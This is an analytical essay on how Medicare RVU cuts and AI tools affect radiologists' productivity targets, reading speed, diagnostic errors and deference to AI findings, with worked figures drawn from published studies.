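In January 2026, CMS cut the work RVUs of most services that doctors don't bill by time, including imaging, by 2.5%, and made the same cut to its estimates of how long the main part of each service takes. According to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2026 MPFS Final Rule*, CMS believes that such services should get more efficient over time and that their RVUs have not reflected this. CMS also distrusts the physician surveys used to set RVUs because few physicians respond and the answers may be biased.

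After the cut, a radiologist with a fixed target has to report about 2.6% more studies (1 ÷ 0.975). Reaching 12,940 units with abdominal CTs alone used to take about 7,130 scans a year and now takes about 7,310. With 1,500 reading hours a year, the time available per CT falls by 19 seconds. An AI tool that saved 19 seconds per CT would leave this radiologist with the same viewing time per scan as before. An employer could also offset the cut by lowering the target to about 12,620 units.

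CMS plans to repeat the adjustment every three years. Two more cuts of 2.5%, in 2029 and 2032, would bring the total increase in studies needed to 7.9%. The next cut could be larger. According to McDermott+'s *A Halloween “treat”*, CMS noted that more recent data would have produced a 3.6% cut for 2026.

The adjustment applies the same percentage to nearly all existing imaging, although CMS accepts that technology affects some services more than others. It is not specifically about AI, whose measured effect on reading time varies widely. Radiologists in Yongin saved a couple of seconds on outpatients' chest X-rays, while the two in Lausanne took longer to look for brain aneurysms with AI. If both types of study lose 2.5% of their value, the radiologist reading brain scans has to read more of them for the same credit, even though the software saved no time. CMS has said it would welcome data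 on individual services.

CMS proposed no second general cut for 2027. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* mentions only corrections to a small number of codes. But Blake (2026), in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, reports that Medicare's payment per unit for most physicians will fall from $33.40 to $32.63. Most of the decrease comes from the end of a temporary 2.5% increase that Congress passed for 2026, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026).

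A lower payment per unit gives the practice a reason to raise a radiologist's target, because the practice would need about 2.4% more Medicare studies to bring in the same income. The number of CTs a radiologist needs to reach a given target stays the same.

### One saving, three time budgets

Suppose a study takes 60 seconds of viewing and 60 seconds of documentation, and AI cuts the documentation to 20 seconds.

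| | Time allowed per study | Studies per hour | Documentation | Left for viewing | Total viewing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 s | 30 | 60 s | 60 s | 30 min |
| AI, target unchanged | 120 s | 30 | 20 s | 100 s | 50 min |
| AI, higher target | 80 s | 45 | 20 s | 60 s | 45 min |
| AI, doubled target | 60 s | 60 | 20 s | 40 s | 40 min |

The department can report 50% more studies before viewing time per study falls below the original 60 seconds. If the target doubles, viewing time falls to 40 seconds, a third less than before the AI.

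The last column could mislead a hospital executive. Even with a doubled target, radiologists spend 40 minutes of every hour looking at images, compared with 30 without AI. The executive could truthfully say that AI had freed radiologists to spend more time on images, even though they would spend less time on each patient's images.

The safe increase in volume depends on how much time the tool saves. The saving in the example is 50%, but real savings are often much smaller. Northwestern's average saving of 15.5% would let volume rise by about 18% before radiologists had to cut back on anything else.

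Even a target based on the 29-second average saving would be too demanding for most of Northwestern's radiologists if a manager applied it to everyone. The 21 who saved only about 5 seconds per X-ray would be about 24 seconds short on each one. They could look at the images for less time, stay late or miss the target.

### Have employers raised targets?

Ruthven and Agten predict that employers and vendors will capture the gains from AI, but there is little direct evidence that employers raised targets after adopting it, and the available support is mostly opinion and analogy. Good evidence would compare contracts or shift schedules from before and after adoption, and would include similar departments without AI because scan volumes are rising anyway.

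Ronnie Sebro, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, compares AI to the move from film to digital image systems (PACS). In RSNA's *Responding to ‘Relentless Growth’ of the Radiologist’s Workload*, Sebro says that PACS made radiologists far more efficient, but that they then faced pressure to interpret more studies instead of getting time back. Issue Number One reports that AI is raising expectations of how many images radiologists can review. Neither source gives productivity targets from before and after AI was introduced. Scans per radiologist rose during one rollout of AI for pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), but that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

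The 46-million-study analysis can't settle the matter either. It ended in early 2024, and it did not separate radiologists with AI from those without.

The saved minutes can go to other patients even if a department doesn't raise its productivity target. If 200 studies are waiting, a radiologist who finishes one early will probably open the next. In *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology* (Hall, 2026), Stanford radiologist David Larson says that departments first responded to growing volumes by expecting radiologists to work harder, and that burnout has exposed the limits of this approach. An unchanged target is therefore weak evidence that radiologists are using the saved time to look longer at each scan, and researchers would have to measure viewing time to find out.

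A legal or professional limit on workload could protect some of that time, but nobody knows where to set it. Bruls and Kwee wrote in 2020 that there was no uniform maximum workload for on-call radiologists. Stephen Waite told RSNA that the data to support universal rules don't exist, although he agrees that accuracy falls beyond some reading speed. Sebro worries that slower readers would feel pressure to work up to a limit that is unsafe for them. He would prefer radiologists to set their own pace, but admits that pressure from administrators can quickly undermine their ability to do so.

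### The patients still in the queue

Using saved time to read more scans can be good for patients, because a cancer on a CT goes unseen until someone reads the scan. According to the paper with the turnaround figures, late reports are associated with longer hospital stays and, for CT and MRI, higher costs. For urgent conditions, faster imaging and treatment are associated with better outcomes, and in routine cases an early result spares the patient some anxiety. These associations don't prove that delays cause harm, since sicker patients may have both slower reports and longer stays, but it's hard to argue that a month's wait for a scan result is harmless.

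A department can sometimes shorten the queue and still give radiologists more time to view each study. Suppose 33 studies arrive for every hour of reading time. Without AI, the radiologists in the example above report 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 3 an hour. If AI cuts documentation to 20 seconds per study and the department allows 100 seconds in total, they report 36 an hour and the backlog shrinks by 3. They also have 80 seconds to view each study instead of 60. If the department allowed only 80 seconds in total, the backlog would shrink by 12 an hour, but viewing time would return to 60 seconds.

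The first few seconds that a department cuts from each study therefore help waiting patients the most, because they turn a growing queue into a shrinking one. Once the backlog is gone, a tight time limit no longer shortens waits by much. The department could then go back to about 109 seconds per study, which is enough to keep up with 33 studies an hour and leaves 89 seconds for viewing. It could also keep the tight limit and schedule fewer radiologists, which would save money but do little for patients. Doctors might also refer more patients once they notice that results come back quickly, and the backlog would then return.

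### Burnout and turnover

Long worklists are also hard on radiologists. Larson describes how demoralizing it is to start the day with studies that are days or weeks old and leave with a list just as long. In an American Medical Association survey that Hall cites, more than 45% of radiologists reported burnout. AI could help if it shortened the list, but it could make things worse if it brought more clicking and higher expectations. Andrew Del Gaizo, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, told Hall that software won't help if it takes radiologists' eyes off the images. He has a commercial interest in distinguishing good tools from bad ones, but his point is reasonable.

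A survey of radiologists in China found more burnout among those who used AI, but because the data come from a single point in time, they can't show whether AI caused it. Overloaded hospitals may have been the quickest to buy AI, and radiologists who are already exhausted may rely on it more. To measure AI's effect on burnout, researchers would have to follow the same radiologists before and after they start using AI and record how many scans they read.

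Radiologists can also respond to a heavy workload by leaving their practice. The research behind the 12,940 figure covered 39,439 radiologists and found that the share who changed practices each year rose by 61% between 2013 and 2022. Turnover fell as workload increased to 12,940 work RVUs, then rose above that level. For academic radiologists, who also teach and do research, the turning point was lower, at 8,820 work RVUs. The initial fall may mean that radiologists like to be busy and well paid, or that those who plan to leave take on less work first.

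More radiologists are also leaving the profession. The American College of Radiology puts the yearly rate at 2.5% in 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014. Those who stay then have less time for each study. If a department allows 80 seconds per study and loses one radiologist in ten, the rest have 72 seconds per study to report the same volume. If documentation still takes 20 seconds, viewing time falls from 60 seconds to 52.

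## Does faster reading miss more?

If hurried radiologists miss no more than unhurried ones, then who gets the time that AI saves matters much less to patients. Three claims get mixed together here, and each could be true without the others: fast radiologists make more errors than slow ones, any given radiologist makes more errors when hurried, and errors become more common as the number of studies in a shift rises. The fastest radiologist in a department may also be its best, and still make more errors if a manager adds ten scans to the list. Another may read every scan at a comfortable pace but make more errors by the fortieth because they are tired.

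A manager who sets a target mainly needs to know whether the same radiologist misses more when reading faster, but most of the research doesn't address this.

### Fast radiologists and slow ones

In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019) compared seven radiologists at two British hospitals who had read 5,191 bowel scans for cancer and polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A radiologist who finds a polyp has to measure and describe it, so a simple average of reading times would make the radiologists who find the most polyps look slow. Obaro and colleagues therefore timed only the scans that each radiologist called normal.

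Radiologists who spent longer on these scans found more polyps that endoscopy or surgery later confirmed. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in the detection rate, which probably means one percentage point on an average rate of about 10%.

The study included only seven radiologists, and the comparison between its two hospitals showed the opposite pattern. Normal scans took an average of 17 minutes at one hospital and 35 minutes at the other, yet the faster hospital confirmed polyps in 12.2% of its scans and the slower one in 9.5%. Different patients or software could explain this, and Obaro and colleagues compared each radiologist's speed only with that of colleagues at the same hospital. Still, the reversal shows how easily comparisons between different people can mislead. The slower radiologists may also have been more thorough for reasons unrelated to time,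 so telling a fast colleague to slow down might not help.

Muroff and Berlin's critique is strongest on this question. According to Radiology Business, they write that some fast radiologists are more accurate than their colleagues and some are less accurate, and that the same is true of slow radiologists. They accept small experiments as pilots but object to applying the results to every practice, and they point out that fatigue, distractions and the length of the working day are hard to account for.

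### The same radiologist in half the time

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey directly tested the effect of hurrying in a pilot study that Keen (2015) calls sobering in *The tradeoff dilemma*. They sorted 53 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis into four levels of difficulty and measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report one. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at normal speed and a different 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed.

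The five radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed (P = .032). Four of the five did worse when hurried.

The P value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same five people read all 60 cases in each group. If speed made no difference, at least four of the five would do worse at the faster speed about 19% of the time by chance. Even if we treat all 120 cases as independent, the plausible range is from about 12% more major misses at the faster speed to about six times as many. The two groups also contained different scans, so a few unusually hard ones could have shifted the result.

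Doubling the speed is also a big change. Even the US radiologists whose daily load grew most between 2018 and early 2024 had an increase of about 31%. The harm might grow steadily as the time per scan shrinks, or it might appear only below some threshold, and two speeds are too few to tell which. The pilot makes it likely that radiologists who report an abdominal CT in half their usual time will miss more, but a department can't use it to estimate how many more findings it would miss if it cut the time by a tenth.

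Experiments with X-rays have had different results. In *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, Whitaker and Cox tested 21 final-year student radiographers, who were training to take images and had also learned to interpret them. Seven students had 15 seconds for each of 30 bone X-rays, seven had 30 seconds, and seven had no time limit.

| Time per X-ray | Accuracy | Abnormalities found | Normal X-rays correctly called normal |
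|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| 30 seconds | 78% | 83% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 76% | 73% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Different students worked at each speed, so one or two weak students in the unlimited group could have produced the pattern. The slowest student in that group was also the least accurate. Students who finished early may have disturbed the others as they left. The experiment didn't include radiologists, so it can't show that hurrying is safe for them.

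The fastest group's advantage came mainly from fewer false positives. Whitaker and Cox describe a similar result from an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, in which 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and made fewer false positive calls under time pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, but they said they couldn't sustain that pace.

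People in a hurry may be less willing to call something abnormal. That would reduce false alarms and sometimes true detections, so overall accuracy could stay the same or improve while they missed more disease.

### How radiologists search an image

An experienced radiologist gets an overall impression of an X-ray almost at once. In some experiments, experts could judge whether an image contained something abnormal after seeing it for a quarter of a second, though they were far from perfect. The radiologist then searches more deliberately, looking directly at one suspicious area after another.

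*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to miss a visible lesion. The radiologist may never look directly at it. They may look at it too briefly to recognize it, since recognition takes about half a second to a second, depending on the type of image. Or they may look long enough but wrongly decide that it doesn't matter.

Time pressure should mostly affect the deliberate search. The first impression takes so little time that a radiologist who reads faster has to look at fewer places or spend less time on each. Radiologists will often still catch obvious abnormalities, but they may miss a faint nodule behind a rib. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, readers missed more cancers when they had a second or less than when they had four seconds or more. In some of those tests, readers did about as well with four seconds as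 with unlimited time.

A CT doesn't allow the same kind of first glance, because the radiologist has to scroll through hundreds of images. Obaro and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which readers who moved faster through a 3D view of the bowel saw less of its lining and found fewer polyps. Hurrying is therefore likely to do more harm on a CT than on a simple X-ray. This may partly explain why the radiologists in New Jersey did worse when they read faster and the students reading bone X-rays didn't.

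### Why hospital records can hide the harm

Researchers can also start from known errors and check how long the radiologist took. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St. George's Hospital in London, did this with two years of missed findings that his department had discussed at its error meetings. He paired each one with an earlier, error-free scan that the same person had reported, matching them on scan type, body part, reason for the scan and time of day.

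AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports that the 27 CTs with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes and their controls took 25.0. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, but reading times varied so much that the CT result is compatible with anything from about 8 minutes faster to almost 10 minutes slower on the scans with errors. Lazic's data therefore can't rule out that radiologists rushed the CTs with errors, since spending 17 minutes on a scan that usually takes 25 is clearly rushing.

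Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues compared 564 CT and MRI examinations on which neuroradiologists at a US academic hospital had made errors with 1,019 on which they hadn't. They matched the examinations by radiologist and type. Those with errors had taken longer to read, 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8. Longer reading times were still associated with more errors after the researchers adjusted for shift volume, weekend work and other factors.

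Difficult scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong, so long reading times and errors will go together even if hurrying raises the risk of error on every scan. This link therefore doesn't show that radiologists should read faster.

| | Scans | Minutes per scan | Scans with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unhurried | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| Easy, hurried | 500 | 7 | 10 |
| Hard, unhurried | 500 | 20 | 30 |
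| Hard, hurried | 500 | 14 | 45 |

Hurrying causes more misses on both easy and hard scans, and raises the total from 35 to 55 per 1,000 scans. But the scans with a miss took an average of 15 minutes to read, compared with 12.6 for the others. A researcher who had only the reading times and the errors would think that slow reading caused the misses.

Matching by type of examination only partly solves this, because examinations of the same type can differ in difficulty. A brain MRI after three operations may be harder to read than one for a first headache. Ivanovic and colleagues also measured reading time from the completion of the previous report, so an interruption could both lengthen the recorded time and cause the error.

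There is also a bias in the opposite direction. A radiologist who overlooks a tumor finishes sooner because they don't have to measure or describe it, so the miss causes the short reading rather than resulting from it. Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how much time the radiologist gets, as Sokolovskaya and colleagues did.

### Errors on busy shifts

The largest dataset on workload comes from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations with 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15%. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

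This looks like strong evidence that busy shifts are dangerous, but a shift with 100 examinations offers more chances for an error than a shift with 20, even if every examination carries the same risk. With a constant risk, the average size of the shift in which an error occurs is the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. The standard deviation was 60.24, so this gives:

67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

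The actual figure was 119, so the difference in volume is about what we would expect if busy shifts did not affect the accuracy of each reading.

The timing of the errors is harder to dismiss. They occurred an average of 9 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. If work arrived evenly through a 12-hour shift and the risk of error stayed the same, the average would be 6 hours. Radiologists may read more scans late in their shifts, but they would have to read many more to account for the difference.

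A Dutch comparison also doesn't account for volume. Ömer Kasalak and colleagues looked at 49 CT errors and found that the radiologist's workload on the day of the error averaged 121% of that person's usual level (Allegretto, 2020, *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*). A constant risk of error per unit of work would produce the same figure if a radiologist's daily workload had a standard deviation of about 46% of its average. That much variation is plausible at a university hospital, where some days include a lot of teaching and meetings. In 15 of the 49 cases, the workload was below the radiologist's average.

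The
 size of the link between shift volume and errors depends on how it is measured. In *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023), shifts with an error averaged 46.6 studies and shifts without one averaged 34.1, a gap of 37%. When Ivanovic's group compared individual examinations from the same hospital's error database, the gap was only 10%, with 50.0 studies on the shift for examinations with an error and 45.4 for those without. The second comparison is fairer because busy shifts also supply more of the error-free examinations. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, so busier shifts do seem to go with more errors per study.

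Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) also calculated error rates directly in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*. They grouped 643 known errors by shift size and divided the number in each group by the number of studies on shifts of that size.

| Studies in the shift | Known errors per 1,000 studies |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
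| 91 or more | 2.07 |

A radiologist who reads 75 studies a shift would make about one more known error every nine shifts at the error rate for shifts of 67 to 90 studies than at the lowest error rate. The real number is probably higher, since the department found errors only through corrected reports and a random review of a few studies. Shifts with 91 or more studies had a lower error rate, but there were too few of them to tell whether the difference is real.

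Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cutoffs that gave the most statistically significant split, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also state that errors were 226% more common on shifts of 67 to 90 studies than on shifts of 19 or fewer, but the rates are 3.03 and 1.34, so the increase is 126%.

The rates don't account for scan difficulty or shift length. If busy shifts contain more simple scans, as Ivanovic and colleagues suggest they may, the true effect of volume is larger. Weekend shifts complicate the finding in the other direction, because the comparison of individual examinations found more errors at weekends and a link with volume only on weekdays.

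A radiologist can get through 60 studies in a shift by spending less time on each or by staying three hours longer, so a high shift volume doesn't necessarily mean fast reading. Shorter reading times and longer shifts might cause errors for different reasons.

### Late in a long session

In Obaro and colleagues' study of bowel scans, radiologists found confirmed polyps on 12.3% of the first scans they read in a day, but on only 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At the faster hospital, they also sped up, from about 20 minutes per normal scan to 16. At the slower hospital, detection fell even though their pace didn't change. Fatigue or boredom therefore seems a better explanation than hurry. Detection could also have fallen because radiologists read higher-risk patients' scans first, but both hospitals normally read scans in date order.

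Evidence from breast screening is more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analyzed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. During a session without a break, the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds at the start to 55 seconds by the 200th woman. The share of women recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.7% to 3.2%, but the share of cancers the experts found did not change significantly.

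A Norwegian analysis of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, found a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases. False positive recalls fell by 19%. The English estimate for detection is similar, at about 4% lower odds of finding a cancer after 100 women, with a plausible range from 11% lower to 2% higher. Both results are compatible with a small loss of detection and a larger reduction in false positive recalls.

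The English experts chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. They could speed up on easy mammograms and slow down on worrying ones. A radiologist with a fixed amount of time has less freedom to do that, so the 25% speedup doesn't show that an employer could safely demand the same speedup.

Experiments outside breast screening have been less reassuring. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six of them, each with 8 to 22 readers. Readers took 9% to 23% less time per case as the session went on, according to AuntMinnieEurope. In the three experiments with the longest sessions, readers also found less disease or raised fewer false alarms. The largest change was in an experiment with 100 chest CTs, where the experimenters had limited the time per case. Detection improved in a short session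 of 27 mammograms.

Results for night work also conflict. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports body CT error rates of 1.1% in the first half of the day shift, 2.6% in the second half, 2.5% in the first half of the night shift and 3.7% in the second. But in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected 25% of junior radiologists' emergency reports from the day and 22% of those from the night, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors had less work per hour at night, which may have offset the effect of working late.

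### What AI could change

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading without AI, and it could overstate or understate the danger of reading quickly with it.

Draft reports could make hurrying less harmful. If a CT normally takes 10 minutes to view and 6 to document, a radiologist who has to finish in 8 minutes, and still needs 6 to dictate, has 2 minutes to look at the images. If a draft cuts documentation to 3 minutes, the same radiologist has 5. Sokolovskaya's participants had to dictate their hurried reports, so part of the harm may have arisen because dictation took nearly as long as usual and left them less time to search the images. Five minutes is still half the original viewing time, and nobody knows how many more findings a radiologist would miss with it.

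The error rates by shift volume would also stop being a good guide if AI took over many of the normal studies, because reading 50 harder studies in a shift could be more tiring than reading 50 from the current mix.

Monthly volume per radiologist nearly doubled during the rollout of AI for pulmonary embolism, while patient mortality did not change. That rules out a large rise in deaths, but most missed findings don't kill patients soon enough or often enough to show up in mortality figures.

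Detection aids could catch lesions that hurried radiologists overlook. How much they help depends on whether the software and the radiologist miss the same lesions. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 of 100 lesions at a comfortable pace and 80 in a hurry, and the AI marks 80. If their misses are unrelated, the AI will mark 16 of the 20 lesions that the hurried radiologist overlooked, leaving 4. If both miss the same 20 faint lesions, the AI won't help with any of them. Even in the first case, the radiologist has to look at each of the 16 marks closely enough to recognize that it is right.

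## Does a hurried radiologist still check the AI?

When detection software misses a lesion, a hurried radiologist has to find it without help, and may be less likely to look for it if the software has wrongly marked the scan as normal. How many of these lesions go unreported depends on whether the radiologist searches the scan as thoroughly as they would without the AI.

### What a second check is worth

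Suppose 1,000 scans each show one abnormality, and the AI misses 100 of them. A radiologist who searches every scan regardless of the AI's result misses 10 of those 100. Now suppose the radiologist skips the search on half of those 100 scans because the AI found nothing, so those 50 abnormalities go unreported. The radiologist also misses 5 of the other 50, for a total of 55 missed abnormalities.

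If the radiologist accepts all of the AI's correct flags, the share of abnormalities that escape both is:

*a* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

Here *a* is the share of abnormalities that the AI misses, *h* is the share of those that the radiologist would also miss when reading alone, and *d* is the share of cases in which the radiologist defers to a negative AI result. The table sets *a* at 10%.

| Deference (*d*) | Joint miss rate if *h* = 10% | Joint miss rate if *h* = 50% |
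|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the radiologist defers fully to the AI, their joint miss rate is the AI's own 10%, however good the radiologist is. The last column describes a radiologist who struggles with the same faint lesions as the AI. This radiologist would catch fewer of the AI's misses even without deferring, so deference adds fewer missed lesions.

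Patients can still be better off with AI than without it, even if the radiologist sometimes defers to it. A radiologist who misses 10% of abnormalities alone would miss 5.5% with this AI at *d* = 0.5. With a weaker AI that misses 20%, the radiologist and AI together miss more abnormalities than the radiologist alone once *d* passes about 0.44.

Hurrying could raise *h*, *d* or both. A radiologist who searches every scan too quickly has a higher *h*, which is the risk studied in experiments on reading speed without AI. If hurrying raises *h* from 10% to 20% and leaves *d* at zero, the joint miss rate rises from 1% to 2%. If it also raises *d* to 0.5, the joint miss rate rises to 6%.

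A radiologist who searches the whole scan, finds nothing and agrees with the AI's negative result has not deferred to it. This makes *d* hard to measure in a hospital, where researchers can see the final diagnosis but not what the radiologist would have concluded without the AI.

### Pulmonary embolism in everyday practice

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 CTs ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. The eight hospital sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the software finds a possible clot, it moves the scan up the worklist and shows an orange alert. Otherwise, the radiologist sees a gray indicator.

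In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly leveled off. They agreed with about 97% of the negative results, and that rate hardly changed.

The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned how accurate the software was, perhaps by seeing what happened to patients whose flags they had rejected. It could also mean that they stopped examining the flags carefully. Either would produce the same curve, and distinguishing them requires knowing how many flags were correct. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are real clots. Radiologists who reject 30 are rejecting at least 15 real clots, so they have something to learn. If they later reject only 12, they are accepting at least 3 false flags. But if 92 of the 100 flags are real, radiologists who reject 12 are still rejecting at least 4 real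 clots and should trust the software more.

Follow-up scans offer only limited evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the AI's flags. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On that second scan, the radiologist and the AI both diagnosed a clot in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. These percentages fit a group of only 26 patients. A new clot can also form within a month, and doctors are more likely to rescan patients they are still worried about.

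The 97% agreement with negative results doesn't show that radiologists deferred to the AI, because careful radiologists working independently would agree with it about as often. About 10% of the scans led to a diagnosis of embolism. If that is the true rate and the AI finds 88% of clots, the average in earlier research that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, about 13 of every 1,000 negative results would be wrong. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in about 18 of every 1,000, which is 98% agreement when each scan counts equally. (The 97% counts each radiologist equally.) They clearly didn't defer every time, but some of the 18 were probably false alarms, so we can't tell how many of the 13 they caught.

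Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the AI's flags. In the first year, the most skeptical 5% rejected at least about 65% of flags, while by the end the median radiologist rejected none. That median may partly reflect how few flags each radiologist saw. A typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and would have seen about seven flags a year. If such radiologists had a 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about 41% of them would reject none in a year by chance.

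The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the image behind a positive flag before signing. The quarter of radiologists who did this least hovered over 8% of flags and agreed with 81%. Those in the third quarter hovered over 26% and agreed with 91%, while the most engaged quarter hovered over 45% and agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the alerts and rely on their own judgment, while the most engaged look for reasons to reject them. If so, two radiologists with the same agreement rate may differ widely in how much they check the AI.

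The rollout is weak evidence about productivity pressure. The average number of embolism scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the time from order to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. But 10 scans are a tiny part of a radiologist's monthly work, which averaged roughly 640 studies in the analysis of 46 million US examinations (about 49 a day over 13 clinical days). The number of radiologists signing embolism scans also fell from 309 before the AI to 187 with it, so the hospitals may simply have given these scans to fewer people.

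The 3.6 hours include waiting for the scanner and in the queue. If the reading itself took 15 minutes, halving it would shorten the interval by only 7.5 minutes, which a slightly longer queue could offset.

Time of day and the number of embolism scans each radiologist read are the closest measures of haste in the data, but neither shows when a radiologist was behind schedule. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's positive flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read many embolism scans agreed with the flags about as often as those who read few.

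### Too little weight on the AI, and still misled

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares radiologists' judgments with and without AI. In the experiment, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Some X-rays came with no other information, and others came with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions or both. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference diagnoses.

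The AI matched these diagnoses better than 78% of the participants did, so seeing its predictions should have helped most of them. The participants' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. They also took 4% longer, or about 7 seconds more on a reading of nearly 3 minutes. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make them more accurate.

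Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

To see how the weights work, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then adds new evidence that should multiply the odds by 4, bringing the probability to 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own, where correct reasoning would give each a weight of 1. The weights act as exponents on the odds:

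(1/4)^0.88 × 4^0.26 ≈ 0.42

Odds of 0.42 are a probability of about 30%, so the radiologist has moved toward the AI's answer, but only a third of the way to the right answer.

Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's help without making radiologists less accurate, because they would still adjust their assessments in the right direction. The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can make them less accurate. Suppose a radiologist notices a hazy patch and correctly decides that it is harmless. The AI then gives a 40% probability of disease because of the same patch, and the radiologist counts the patch again and becomes more suspicious. In the experiment, AI helped when it gave a probability near zero and made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range, and these effects roughly canceled out.

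Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. Even when they treated a missed disease as extremely harmful, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, also advocates dividing cases between radiologists and AI.

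Delegation would prevent deference, because radiologists would never see the AI's answers on the studies they read. But no one would check the AI on the other studies, so it would have to miss very little. The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time, while a real chest X-ray can contain several. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one could change how cases are divided. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would go to the two together.

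The participants were reluctant to trust the AI, but they had no time limits. A radiologist with 30 studies waiting may not be as reluctant.

### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers deliberately gave radiologists bad advice, with much more worrying results. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of expertise.

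*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the figures.

| Experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are too large to dismiss, but they overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Correct suggestions probably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone, which accounts for part of each difference. The figures also aren't enough to calculate *d*, because that would require knowing how the same radiologists rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

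An experiment at the University of Nottingham had that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. On 14 cases in which the AI had missed the cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The miss rate therefore rose from 29% to 61%. If deference explains the whole increase:

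*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.29 = 0.61

This gives a *d* of about 0.45, so the readers would have missed nearly half of the cancers they could have found alone. The estimate is rough because it comes from medians and few cases.

It may also be too high because the session with AI always came second, and by then the readers may have become less willing to recall women for further tests. Their specificity also rose, from 21% to 39%, on healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. A general reluctance to recall would raise specificity and lower sensitivity even if the readers did not defer to the AI. Low AI scores may also have reassured the readers. In one published example, the AI marked three places on a normal mammogram but gave them scores of only 10% to 35%, and fewer readers recalled the woman with AI than without it.

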